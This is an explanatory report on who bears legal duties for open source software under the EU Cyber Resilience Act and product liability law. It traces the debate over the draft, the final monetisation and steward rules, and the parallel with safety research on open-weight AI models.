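# Software liability rules, open source contribution and safety research on open AI models

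## What do liability, open source and open models mean?

Open source software is software whose source code is public and whose licence lets anyone use it, change it and pass it on. Companies routinely build it into products they sell, often without paying the people who wrote it or knowing who they are. If one of these components fails and a customer loses files or money, the company that sold the product might be liable, or the person who wrote the component might be. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA), passed in 2024, is a recent attempt to settle part of that question, and it covers nearly all digital products. Lasota's *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments* cites an estimate that up to 90% of the software developed today has open source elements.

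In July 2025, a Fortune 500 company preparing for the CRA emailed Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a free program for moving data across the internet. He had no contract with the company and had never heard from it before. It wanted him to fill in a nine-question form within two weeks about a version of curl that was more than two and a half years old. Stenberg published the exchange as *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Request* (2025), noting that most of the answers were already public. He told the company he would gladly help once it had a support contract.

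He describes a similar earlier message in *LogJ4 Security Inquiry* (2022). The insurer MetLife addressed him as a "partner" and gave him 24 hours to report on his exposure to a flaw in Log4j, a component that curl does not use. When he asked for a contract first, the insurer asked whether he was saying that it was not his customer, which he was. Two emails to one maintainer cannot show how common such requests are, but both companies made the natural mistake of treating someone who writes free code as a supplier, with a supplier's obligations, when he had sold them nothing.

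### How a component travels from author to product

Some open source software is written by volunteers in their spare time, and some by employees whose companies depend on a project and pay them to improve it. A company may also write a program itself, publish the code and earn its money from support or related services. Non-profit foundations give many projects a legal home and shared infrastructure. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 2,141 developers behind a single release of Linux, the core of a widely used operating system, including 333 who had never contributed to it before. Most projects are far smaller. Every project needs a maintainer, who decides which proposed changes go in and keeps the software working afterwards.

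Log4j shows how a flaw in contributed code can reach companies' systems. It is a free component that records what a program does, and the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, supports it. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a United States government panel, traces the flaw to a feature that a community member submitted in 2013. The Log4j team accepted the feature through its standard process and included it in the 2014 general release. Programmers then embedded Log4j in thousands of other packages, which companies built into their own systems. By mid-December 2021, almost 7,000 open source projects depended on Log4j.

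In late November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported that attackers could use the feature to take broad control of a machine. While the foundation was still preparing a fix, someone else made the flaw public. Defenders then had to find every copy without a customer list. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Cyber Safety Review Board pointed to the volunteer-based community's lack of resources for expert code audits, rather than to sloppiness at the foundation, which had clear roles for vetting and testing new code.

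Programmers call the maker of a component "upstream" and anyone who builds it into something else "downstream". Upstream developers rarely know who uses their work, and downstream companies may not know what their own products contain. This matters for any rule about who pays, because a firm that knows its customers can charge them for a risk or turn down the sale, while someone who gives code to the whole world can do little more than decide whether to publish it.

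### What an "as is" clause can and cannot do

Open source authors have long used licences to protect themselves from liability. *The MIT License*, a well-known example published by the Open Source Initiative, grants permission to use, change and sell the software, but provides it "as is", without warranty of any kind. The authors accept no liability for any claim, "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise" (a tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessness, that a person can sue over without a contract). This bargain is easy to defend because the user takes on the risk in exchange for free software.

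But a licence is an arrangement between the author and whoever accepts it. A company that copies the code has accepted it, while a family that buys the finished product has probably never seen it, and a government inspector is not a party to it. Two private parties cannot agree away a duty that one of them has to the public, just as a restaurant cannot escape a hygiene inspection by printing on the menu that guests eat at their own risk.

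Lawmakers also protect some private claims from contract terms. Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its law on compensation for defective products, bars any contract term that would limit or exclude liability towards the injured person. The EU's own open source licence, the *European Union Public Licence, version 1.2* (2017), which the Open Source Initiative has approved, provides software "as is" and disclaims most damages. The disclaimer does not cover wilful misconduct or harm done directly to people, and the licensor stays liable under product liability statutes as far as they apply. The MIT licence has no such sentence, but the limit still binds its users wherever the statute applies.

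Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and they cannot claim for property or data they use only for their profession. So if a downstream company loses business because a free component broke, the "as is" disclaimer may still be the component author's best defence against the company's claim, to the extent national law allows it.

### One failed component, three kinds of exposure

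Suppose a company sells a device for storing family photographs. The device uses a free library for reading image files, which a programmer wrote as a hobby and the company downloaded. An attacker uses a flaw in the library to break in and delete one owner's pictures. The law can respond in three ways, which differ in who acts, what they have to show and who receives the money.

A regulatory duty is an obligation that an authority enforces, usually by fines or by barring a product from the market. In this case the authority would examine how the company behaved before and after the flaw came to light. Under the CRA, a manufacturer must take due care over the components it builds in, including free ones. For example, it might check that a library gets regular security updates, or look it up in public databases of known flaws. If the manufacturer finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainer, repair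 its own product and share any fix it has written. The authority can act even if nobody has been harmed. If it fines the company, the owner of the lost photographs gets none of the money.

This changes how to read the email to Stenberg, because the duty to check belongs to the company selling the product. The company can do much of this using what a project already publishes. It may also ask the maintainer for help, and the maintainer may charge for it.

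Liability, by contrast, is an obligation to compensate someone for harm, and the person harmed enforces it in court. One form is negligence, liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The owner of the photographs would have to show that the company's carelessness caused the loss. If the company had ignored a public warning about the library for a year, the owner would have a decent case. If it had tested the library and repaired the flaw within days of learning about it, the claim would probably fail, and the owner would bear the loss. The owner could also try suing the hobbyist. National law determines whether a volunteer has any duty of care towards a stranger several steps downstream, and the directive does not affect claims on such grounds.

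Strict liability does not depend on how careful the company was. The owner must still prove that the device was defective and that the defect caused damage. A device is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The company can lose even if it tested the library conscientiously, because the directive makes it liable for a component it built in as well as for its own work. It cannot reduce what it owes the owner by arguing that the attacker was also responsible. It does keep some defences, for instance that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The directive does not apply to the hobbyist, who supplied the library outside any commercial activity.

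A single failure can trigger all three, and a breach of a regulatory duty can strengthen a private claim. If the owner shows that the device broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of damage, the court must presume that the device was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A company that neglects its duties under the CRA may therefore be fined and also have a weaker defence when a customer sues.

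The CRA mainly imposes regulatory duties, which authorities enforce, and its preamble leaves compensation to the directive. Consumer groups can also bring collective actions over breaches of the CRA. People on all sides of the debate tend to call all of this "liability". Lasota, for example, describes open source groups as reacting to "CRA-imposed liability regimes". This usage is somewhat misleading, because protection against one kind of legal exposure may not help against another. The CRA exempts certain open source foundations from its fines, for instance, but that exemption is no defence to a lawsuit.

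### Open models and the people who study them

Artificial intelligence now has a similar supply chain. To train a model, a developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model gives useful output. Many developers keep the weights private and let customers send questions to the model over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify.

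In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open source publishing system Drupal, sets out the steps from training a model to using it in a product. One organisation trains and releases the model, and a repository such as Hugging Face hosts the files. Another team may fine-tune the model (train it further for some purpose), and a product builder then connects it to data, tools and users. Buytaert, who says he supports open weights, argues that the rules should make each of these parties answer for the choices it controls. He concedes that a developer that has published weights can't recall every copy or ensure that its safeguards stay in place.

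Weights alone are enough to run a model and to change it, but they do not reveal the data and code used to train it. Some developers also publish the training code and data, which lets outsiders look for the examples behind a particular behaviour or repeat the training with something altered. "Open model" is used loosely for both kinds of release. The CRA defines free and open source software more strictly, requiring openly shared source code and a licence that grants full rights to use, modify and redistribute it. A bare set of weights, or a model whose licence forbids certain uses, may not qualify, so an exemption written for open source software does not automatically protect whoever releases a model.

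Red-teaming, one of several ways researchers study model safety, means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm. For example, a tester might look for phrasings that get the model to explain how to make a weapon, so that its developer can fix the weakness before someone exploits it.

Interpretability is research into how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. A researcher might find a pattern of activity that appears just before a model refuses a request, suppress that pattern, and see whether the model still refuses.

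White-box research is any work that needs access to a model's parameters or internal activity, not only its answers. Most interpretability research is white-box. Some red-teaming is too, such as using a program to calculate from the parameters which input will defeat the model's safeguards. Typing trick questions into a chat window doesn't count, because it needs only the replies. A company's own staff can do white-box research on a closed model, and the company can let in outsiders on its own terms, but anyone can do it on an open-weight model without asking the company for access.

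A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear legal consequences. Open source groups warned of one among programmers, and a similar worry applies to open models. Developers facing legal risk might release fewer models, leaving outsiders with less to study. Researchers might also hold back because of the legal risk to themselves, especially if they publish altered models or tools for breaking safeguards. The parallel is imperfect, since an open source contributor helps make the software that may fail, while a safety researcher usually examines a model that others made. Still, if legal risk changes who contributes code, would it also change who studies open models?

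## Why did open source groups fight the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act?

The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed the Cyber Resilience Act on 15 September 2022. In the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)454* (2022), which EU Monitor reproduces, the Commission estimated that cybercrime cost the world €5.5 trillion a year by 2021 and tied this to successful attacks on hardware and software. One of its examples was WannaCry, a malicious program that spread through a flaw in Windows to 200,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017. In another, attackers used a network administration tool from the company Kaseya to reach more than 1,000 businesses, and a supermarket chain had to close all 500 of its shops in Sweden.

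The Commission blamed two market failures. Makers sold products with widespread flaws and repaired them inconsistently, and buyers could not tell which products were secure. These problems reinforce each other, because buyers who can't identify the more secure product have no reason to pay more for it, so its maker has little reason to spend money on security. Lasota adds that customers often stay with a product after a security failure because switching is expensive, so they bear much of the cost.

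EU law already set security requirements for some goods, such as wireless devices, but not for most software sold on its own. The Commission considered regulating only physical products and the software inside them, but chose the broadest option, which covered all software and so brought open source into the law. It estimated that this option would save companies €180 billion to €290 billion a year in the cost of incidents.

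The proposal extended the rules behind the CE mark, the label by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. *The CRA is not about open source* (2026) points out that the same regime covers toys, radio equipment and machinery. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer at the start of the supply chain, normally a business that can add the cost of compliance to its price. Someone who writes a free component is also at the start of a supply chain, but charges nothing that could cover that cost.

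### Why "commercial activity" was the disputed phrase

The Commission tried to leave volunteers out. Recital 10 of its draft, part of the explanatory text that precedes a law's binding articles, exempted open source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". It also gave examples of commercial activity: charging for the software, charging for technical support, running a platform that earns money from other services, or using personal data for anything beyond improving the software. The articles did not define "commercial activity", and they treated anyone who marketed a product under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge", as a manufacturer.

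Paid support was the clearest difficulty. NLnet Labs, a non-profit that writes free software for running the internet, relies on donations and support contracts. In *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act*, written for NLnet Labs in November 2022, Aertsen concluded that the recital put those contracts squarely within the law. The closest he could find to a definition was in the EU's Blue Guide, a non-binding manual on product rules. Under the guide, officials decide case by case, considering how regularly a product is supplied, its characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally fall outside. Aertsen asked whether anyone would call an operating system that its developers had given away for 35 years an occasional supply.

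The Eclipse Foundation, a Belgian non-profit association that hosts more than 400 open source projects, applied the same guide to itself. Eclipse Foundation's *European Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) lists the reasons it would probably count as commercial. Hundreds of businesses belong to it, and many of its contributors are full-time employees of those businesses. Companies can use its software immediately, and they would otherwise pay for software of that quality. It also releases on schedule, and its best-known programming tool had not missed a release date in over 15 years. On this reading, regular releases and high quality counted toward making a project commercial even if all its software was free. The foundation called these points assumptions and invited corrections, but nothing in the recital ruled them out.

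It was harder to tell whether donations counted as commercial activity, because the recital did not mention them. Kolkman (2022), in *The EU's Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem*, asked whether sponsoring a foundation would count and found no answer in the text. Kolkman works for the Internet Society, a non-profit, but was giving his own view. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, went further and argued that a developer who accepted even a tip could be liable for damages if a flaw in the code ended up in someone else's product. This overstated the draft, because tips were not among the recital's examples and damages were a matter for product liability law, not the CRA. Still, the worry about donations persisted. Gesellschaft für Informatik's October 2023 slides, *Auswirkungen des CRA auf die europaeische Wirtschaft*, list revenue beyond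 occasional donations as a sign of commercial activity.

Critics disagreed about how to fix the draft. The Open Source Initiative wanted to drop the "commercial activity" test. In its submission to the Commission, *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it's dangerous*, it argued that a company's commercial use of a program often has nothing to do with what the program's maintainers earn, so no list of commercial activities would help. It also wanted the exemption in a binding article, with "shall" in place of "should". GitHub, the largest code-hosting website, thought better wording could fix the test. Its *Making the Cyber Resilience Act work for open source software developers* (2023) proposed replacing "commercial activity" with "paid or monetised product" and stating that support, consulting and sponsorship did not count.

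### What the critics expected to go wrong

Much of the anger was about paperwork that open source groups had no revenue to pay for. Eclipse estimated that its projects published several hundred releases a year. For each one, it would have to assess the security risks, write technical documentation, have an officer sign a declaration and keep the papers available for at least ten years. Projects that the draft classed as critical might also need an outside auditor. The draft also required manufacturers to be able to notify users of updates, but most Eclipse projects have no way of knowing who their users are. These were fair readings of the draft if Eclipse was a manufacturer. Eclipse also predicted that the duties would "cripple" the foundation, even though it thought itself better prepared than most organisations.

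According to Aertsen, an estimated 2,000 installations ran one of NLnet Labs' programs and 1,400 networks used another, yet fewer than ten of these users paid towards development. A toaster company can spread the price of an audit over every toaster it sells, but NLnet Labs expected to pay for one with money it would otherwise spend on writing software.

Some duties also conflicted with how open source projects work. The draft allowed anyone to publish unfinished software that did not meet its requirements, but only for a limited testing period. Eclipse projects publish test versions nightly or weekly and often leave them online permanently so that testers can trace when a fault appeared. Their licences let people use these versions for any purpose. Eclipse and Kolkman both concluded that open source projects could not meet the condition, an objection that did not depend on predicting anyone's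 behaviour.

The draft's fines, which could reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, added to the alarm. GitHub warned that maintainers who accepted donations might face penalties. Critics offered no evidence that an authority would seek anything close to the maximum from a volunteer, but a hobbyist might still reasonably be frightened. In *The Cyber Resilience Act introduces uncertainty and risk*, the Open Source Initiative described developers who would pay for legal advice only to hear "maybe".

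Security specialists had a different complaint, about Article 11. A manufacturer that learned attackers were exploiting a flaw in its product would have 24 hours to tell ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass the details to national response teams. EFF objected that a proper fix can take weeks or months. It predicted that in the meantime more people would learn of the open flaw, a government store of such flaws would attract spies, and companies would rush out shallow fixes. The rule covered only flaws that attackers were already using, but a leak could bring in many more attackers, as with the Log4j flaw.

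Some critics warned that programmers might withhold code from Europe. In October 2022 Kolkman called it "not unthinkable" that developers elsewhere would adopt licences barring distribution there. The Open Source Initiative later suggested that small projects might block European internet addresses, as many small publications had done to avoid the EU's privacy law. Some people replied that nobody would give up so large a market. The Initiative answered that a programmer in Nebraska gains nothing from that market when a European company profits from his code. By September 2023, with final negotiations about to begin, the warnings had grown stronger. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source and the CRA* (2023) predicted that much of the world's open source software "will likely soon be" blocked in the EU or marked as unsuitable for it.

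People made these forecasts with growing confidence but without new evidence about what developers intended to do. The argument about incentives is still sound, because an unpaid author loses little by blocking European users, so even a small legal risk could be enough reason to do it. The hobbyists most likely to leave were also the people the exemption was most likely to protect, so uncertainty alone might have driven them out.

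On 17 April 2023, about a dozen open source organisations, including Eclipse, the Open Source Initiative and Linux Foundation Europe, signed the *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). They predicted a "chilling effect on open source software development as a global endeavour". The same week, Gabriele Columbro, head of Linux Foundation Europe, told ITPro that the draft would "change the entire community dynamic" (*EU's Cyber Resilience Act would benefit from US' open source approach*, 2023).

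The signatories mainly wanted to be heard, and proposed no new wording. They complained that the EU was about to regulate most of the software in Europe without consulting the people who made it in any depth. The complaint was fair, since the Commission's list of those it consulted includes manufacturers, importers, consumer groups and auditors, but not open source foundations. However, the Commission had also held a public consultation that anyone could answer, and received 176 replies. Aertsen later admitted that his side had noticed the law only after the proposal was published.

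### The case against exempting everything

Kolkman recommended that the articles put all software produced under open source licences clearly out of scope, but elsewhere in the piece he limited the exemption to software distributed on a not-for-profit basis and agreed that the law should cover products that companies sell. Taken literally, the recommendation would have let a company that sells security cameras escape the rules for their software by publishing its code.

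In *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*, published in September 2023, the Open Source Initiative acknowledged that excluding open source as such "would open a significant loophole for openwashing", meaning the use of an open source label to avoid obligations. It wanted to exempt the work of developing software in the open and hold whoever profits directly from deploying the software responsible for it. APELL, an association of open source businesses, explicitly supported the law's aims in *Europe's Open Source Industry's Statement on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). Lasota reports that some consumer and civil society groups also wanted regulation, and that corporate demands for a full exclusion caused concern. The main open source groups and the Commission therefore agreed that sellers should carry the duties, but disagreed about whether the draft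 would achieve that.

### From the July drafts to the November agreement

Once the Commission has proposed a law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each prepare a version and then negotiate. Nicola Danti, an Italian member, was responsible for Parliament's version. In his report, which the industry committee debated on 25 April 2023, he already sought to avoid putting too much responsibility on open source developers, according to Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act, 'Danti' report seeks to avoid placing too much responsibility*.

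The committee's draft of July 2023 gave the critics several things they had wanted. It stated in an article that the Act covered only commercial activity, freed individual contributors from any duties and made clear that merely hosting code did not make a website a distributor. But it also introduced a test based on who controlled a project. A project would generally be commercial if its main contributors worked for companies and they or their employers could decide which changes went in. Recurring donations from companies would also count as commercial activity.

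The control test would have covered companies that ran a project alone and profited from it, but also many shared projects whose maintainers are employed by companies. GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* warned, a week before the committee vote, that projects might ban maintainers employed by companies and that companies might forbid their staff to contribute. GitHub exaggerated when it wrote that a single company employee with the power to approve changes would bring a project under the law, since the draft referred to the main contributors. Even so, the rule would have discouraged companies from paying people to maintain free software, which is one of the few reliable ways to keep it maintained. Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, also thought the committee had made parts of the text worse. DevClass reported that the committee approved its draft on 19 July by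 61 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions.

National governments took a different approach. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 13 July, considered only how someone supplied the software, regardless of how it had been developed or who had financed it. Charging for support could still be commercial, but not if the fee only covered costs. GitHub preferred this version, which covered both donations and employed contributors in one sentence.

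Both institutions kept a duty to report flaws early and tried to make reporting safer. The Council gave national response teams a larger role and called for technical measures to reduce the risk of reporting unfixed flaws. Parliament's committee kept the 24-hour warning but exempted small and medium-sized manufacturers, and it limited who could see details of unfixed flaws.

During the autumn, negotiators worked on a separate category for foundations, the "open-source software steward", with lighter duties and no financial penalties. Their early drafts were muddled. In *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, the Dutch programmer Bert Hubert pointed out that software counted as collaborative only if no single person controlled it. His one-man project would therefore fail the test, but it might pass if he gave a friend equal rights over the code. He proposed instead requiring manufacturers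 to invest in the security of the free components they use, since they were the ones earning money.

On 30 November 2023, negotiators agreed that supplying open source software is not a commercial activity if its manufacturer does not monetise it, according to OpenForum Europe's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023). They also kept the Council's rule that a project does not become commercial merely because a company donates to it or has employees working on it. It was still unclear what counted as monetising. Within days, Even (2023), a developer on a mailing list for mapping software, asked in *Cyber Resilience Act staying informed on updates* whether paid consulting did.

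It is hard to say exactly what changed the legislators' minds. Lasota credits the combined efforts of open source groups, as does Alden (2025) in *Open source and the Cyber Resilience Act*, a report for the Linux news site LWN. When Parliament announced the deal, it quoted a negotiator as saying that they had "addressed the concerns of the open-source community". The open letter may have mattered less than its fame suggests. The committee was debating Danti's report only eight days after the letter came out, whereas the Commission had received detailed submissions in January. Mike Milinkovich, who runs Eclipse, told heise online in October 2023 that the meeting the signatories had offered had not taken place.

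The wording that the negotiators adopted suggests that specific drafting proposals had some influence. GitHub had asked in January for a test based on whether someone monetised the software, and the negotiators adopted one. They kept the commercial test, which the Open Source Initiative had wanted to drop altogether. The match with GitHub's proposal is not proof, because the Commission's own recital already used the verb "monetise". It is impossible to tell from the drafts whether the threats to withdraw code made anyone listen to those proposals. In *What I learned in Brussels*, Aertsen (2024) looked back on 17 months of lobbying and was proud of what people without experience in EU politics had managed to do, but also thought that they "got lucky on this one".

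## What did the final Cyber Resilience Act settle?

The European Parliament and the Council signed the CRA on 23 October 2024 as Regulation 2024/2847, and it entered into force that December. Under the final text, someone's obligations for a piece of open source software depend mainly on whether they control it and whether they earn money from it.

| Role | Who has it | Duties under the CRA | Maximum fine |
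|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Anyone who gives code to an open source project that someone else is responsible for | None | None |
| Individual maintainer | A person who runs an open source project without monetising it | None | None |
| Steward | An organisation that keeps such a project going, where the software is meant for commercial use | A security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reporting | None |
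| Manufacturer | Whoever supplies a digital product commercially under their own name | Secure design, risk assessment, documentation, updates, reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### What counts as open source, and who is responsible for it

Under Article 3(48), software is free and open source only if its source code is openly shared and its licence grants full rights over it. Fermigier (2026), in *Première échéance au 11 septembre et bilan pour le logiciel libre*, an article for the French site LinuxFr.org, gives an example that meets only the second condition. A contractor writes a program for one client and delivers it under a free licence, but nobody publishes the code, so the contractor is an ordinary manufacturer. Public code under a licence that forbids commercial use also falls outside the definition, because the licence does not grant full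 rights.

Meeting both conditions does not exempt a product from the law. The law treats a company that sells open source software like any other manufacturer, with one concession. The CRA lists "important" products, such as password managers, that may need an outside assessment. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide to the law, manufacturers of open source products on that list may use the lighter procedure for ordinary products, which lets them assess their own work. Even a project that turned out to be commercial could therefore avoid the cost of outside auditors, which the Eclipse Foundation had feared in 2023.

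Recital 18 excludes from the Act anyone who contributes code to open source software that is "not under their responsibility", but does not define responsibility. The Commission filled this gap, and several others, in guidance published on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance as non-binding, with 67 practical examples.

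According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission holds that a project is the responsibility of whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. A programmer who contributes code without controlling any of these is not responsible, even if thousands of products end up containing it. The community member who submitted the flawed Log4j feature in 2013 would therefore have had no duties. Under the Commission's March draft, as summarized in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* by another law firm, Hogan Lovells, permission to approve changes did not make someone responsible either. By contrast, under the parliamentary draft of July 2023, a company's employees could make a project commercial by controlling what went into it.

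### How the monetisation test works

The articles of the CRA still do not define "commercial activity". Recital 18 contains the test that negotiators agreed on in November 2023, which is whether the manufacturer monetises the software. When other companies build a component into their products, only monetisation by the component's original manufacturer counts. A camera company can therefore earn millions from a product containing a free library without making the library commercial.

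The Open Source Initiative wanted the exemption in a binding article, but the final Act put it in recital 18. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but recitals are not themselves binding. This weakness is probably modest, because "commercial activity" is vague enough that a court would need some guide to its meaning, and recital 18 is unusually detailed.

The recital addresses the reasons the Eclipse Foundation gave in 2023 for thinking it might be commercial. Regular releases do not by themselves make a project commercial, and the recital also contains the Council's rule on company donations and employed contributors. Development by a non-profit organisation is not commercial either, as long as the organisation is set up so that all earnings after costs go to non-profit aims. This should help NLnet Labs, which had expected its support contracts to bring it under the law.

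Recital 15 is harder to apply. It keeps the draft's signs of commercial activity, such as charging a price or using the software as a platform for other paid services, but paid technical support now counts only if its price exceeds the cost of providing it. Donations now count too, if they exceed the costs of designing, developing and providing the product.

The recital then adds that accepting donations "without the intention of making a profit" is not commercial. A maintainer whose donations happened to exceed the costs could find support in the recital for calling the activity either commercial or non-commercial.

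In its guidance, the Commission chose the generous reading. Orrick reports that a donation link does not show an intention to profit, even if donations exceed the product's costs. Donations count as a price only if, considering all the circumstances, people effectively have to donate to get the software or some of its functions. Under the more detailed March draft, according to Hogan Lovells, donations could amount to a price if essential functions or updates depended on them, or if donors received contractual advantages beyond ordinary community perks.

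The Commission also said that merely giving users the option to buy support, training or consulting separately does not put free software on the market. This answers the question about paid consulting that Even raised in December 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with recital 15, under which charging more than cost for support may be a sign of commercial activity. The two are compatible if the recital covers only support that users must buy to get the software, but the recital contains no such limit.

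The European Commission acknowledged in its March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively. National authorities enforce the CRA and will probably follow the guidance, since it exists partly to keep their decisions consistent. A maintainer who follows the guidance has little to fear from a regulator for now, but the Commission could still revise it and a court could disagree with it.

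### What a steward has to do

Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, "other than a manufacturer", that systematically provides sustained support for developing specific open source products intended for commercial activities, and ensures their viability. Recital 19 explains that such products include components that manufacturers build into their own products and regularly support with code or money.

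A steward must be a legal person, meaning an organisation with its own legal identity, such as a company or a registered association. An individual can therefore never be a steward, however important the project. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, writes in its *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) that most of the open source community will qualify under the steward framework. This can't be true of people who run projects in their own names, who have no duties under the Act.

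Under Recital 19, businesses that develop and publish open source software can be stewards, not just charities. The recital counts hosting code, governing a project and steering its development as forms of support. Hosting code for anyone who signs up probably doesn't by itself make a website a steward, because it doesn't ensure the viability of any specific project.

Article 24 requires stewards to adopt a cybersecurity policy and document it so that an authority can check it. The policy must encourage developers to build secure software, deal with flaws effectively, share what they learn with the open source community and report flaws voluntarily. If an authority asks, stewards must also work with it to reduce the software's risks and hand over the policy documents.

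The third duty is to report, and it is narrower than a manufacturer's. A steward must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, but only to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. It must also report severe security incidents, and inform users about them, to the extent that the incidents affect systems it provides for development. For example, an attacker might break into a foundation's build servers and slip malicious code into a release. Article 24 applies to stewards the paragraphs that require manufacturers to report, but does not mention the separate paragraphs that set deadlines of 24 and 72 hours, so it is unclear whether stewards will have the same deadlines.

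Stewards do not have to assess the risks of each release, write technical documentation or declare that the software conforms to the law. They are not allowed to use the CE mark, because they have not done the work it requires.

Article 64(10) exempts stewards from administrative fines for any infringement, but its wording contains a mistake. As published in November 2024, it lifts the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9, while the largest fine is in paragraph 2. The exemption must have been meant to cover paragraph 2 as well, because the same provision exempts small businesses from the fine for sending an early warning late, which is in that paragraph. Recital 120 also confirms that stewards face no fines for any infringement, and that member states should not impose other financial penalties on them.

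Manufacturers, by contrast, can be fined up to the maximum if they break the essential security requirements or their duties under Articles 13 and 14. That maximum is the same as in the Commission's draft. It is €25 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion and still €15 million for one with a turnover of €2 million, although the authority must take the company's size into account and recital 120 requires proportionate fines. An authority can also take the product off the market.

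### Four cases

**A hobbyist who takes donations.** The programmer who wrote the image library in the earlier example receives €4,000 a year through a donation link on her website and spends €300 on hosting. She has no duties under the CRA, even though companies use her library in their products, because the guidance allows her to keep the surplus and an individual cannot be a steward. If she gave security updates only to donors, the donations would look like a price and she would probably become a manufacturer. If she sold a second version with extra features, she would be the manufacturer of that version, while the free one would stay outside the law.

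Suppose she transfers the project to a non-profit foundation, which hosts the code and coordinates releases. Several camera companies pay for the work and assign employees to it. The foundation is a steward, so it needs a security policy but not a declaration for each of the several hundred releases a year that Eclipse had worried about. It can also leave its nightly test versions online. Article 4 still sets a time limit on unfinished software, but only for software made available on the market, and the foundation's software is not.

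Many open source companies publish a free "community" edition and sell another with more features. Such a company is the manufacturer of the paid edition. Orrick reports that the Commission does not consider the free edition to be on the market, even if its code is almost identical, and that it gives the company a steward's duties for that edition.

Fermigier doubts that the law permits this because of how it defines a steward. In English, a steward is a legal person "other than **a** manufacturer". Read strictly, that would stop a company that makes any product from being the steward of another. The French text has "autre que **le** fabricant", or "other than **the** manufacturer", which suggests the manufacturer of the supported product. On that reading, a company could sell one program and be the steward of a different one, but Fermigier argues that it could not be the steward of a free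 edition of the program it sells. All 24 language versions have equal legal force, and he concludes that the Commission has granted companies something that none of them provides.

He is right that the versions conflict, but his conclusion about the French text holds only if the two editions are the same product. According to Orrick, the Commission treats variants with different components, configurations or functions as distinct products. On that view, the company is not acting as "the manufacturer" of the free edition, so the French wording causes no difficulty. The strict English reading also fits poorly with recital 19, which explicitly includes businesses among the stewards. When language versions differ, the Court of Justice normally looks at a law's purpose and general scheme, so the Commission's interpretation has a reasonable chance of being upheld.

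Even if the Court rejected it, the company would not automatically owe a manufacturer's CRA duties for both editions. A free edition that nobody monetises is not on the market, so without steward status the company might have no duties for it. The greater risk is that an authority decides the free edition is monetised. This could happen if the company used it to collect personal data for advertising, or built it as a platform for selling other services. The company would then owe a manufacturer's full duties for both editions.

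The company that sells the photo storage device, which uses a free library, is the manufacturer of the whole device. Article 13(5) requires it to check the library, even though nobody has placed the library on the market. The riskier the component, the more checking it needs. Orrick points out that the company does not become responsible for making the library itself comply with the CRA.

Article 13(6) requires the company to report a flaw in the library to the hobbyist who maintains it, repair its own device and share any fix. The hobbyist has no duty to reply, accept the fix or publish a new release.

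Even if she lost interest in the library years ago, the device maker must still deal with flaws in it for the whole support period, which is at least five years unless people are likely to use the device for less time. The company therefore has a practical reason to get its fix into the original library, since otherwise it may have to reapply its patch to each new version it takes. Hubert proposed in 2023 that manufacturers be required to invest in the free components they use. The final law requires them to share their own fixes but not to pay for fixes made by others.

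### Who has to report, and since when

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for an exploited flaw, and within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. Manufacturers must also tell affected users.

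Fermigier explains that a manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw in a free component only if its own product contains the vulnerable code and that code can be reached. For example, a device maker whose product never runs the faulty part of a library does not have to report that flaw.

Reports go through a single platform run by ENISA. The manufacturer's national response team then passes them to the teams in other countries where the product is available. According to the European Union's page on reporting, the national team may delay this step in exceptional circumstances for good security reasons, and the Commission adopted detailed rules for such delays in December 2025. EFF had objected that early reports would spread knowledge of unfixed flaws. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline and tried to limit the danger by controlling who receives the details. Very small and small businesses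 must also meet the deadline, but authorities can't fine them for sending the early warning late.

The reporting duty covers products that companies sold before the law applied. The duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for flaws, but it must report any exploited flaw it learns about. It may therefore have to report a flaw that the CRA doesn't require it to repair.

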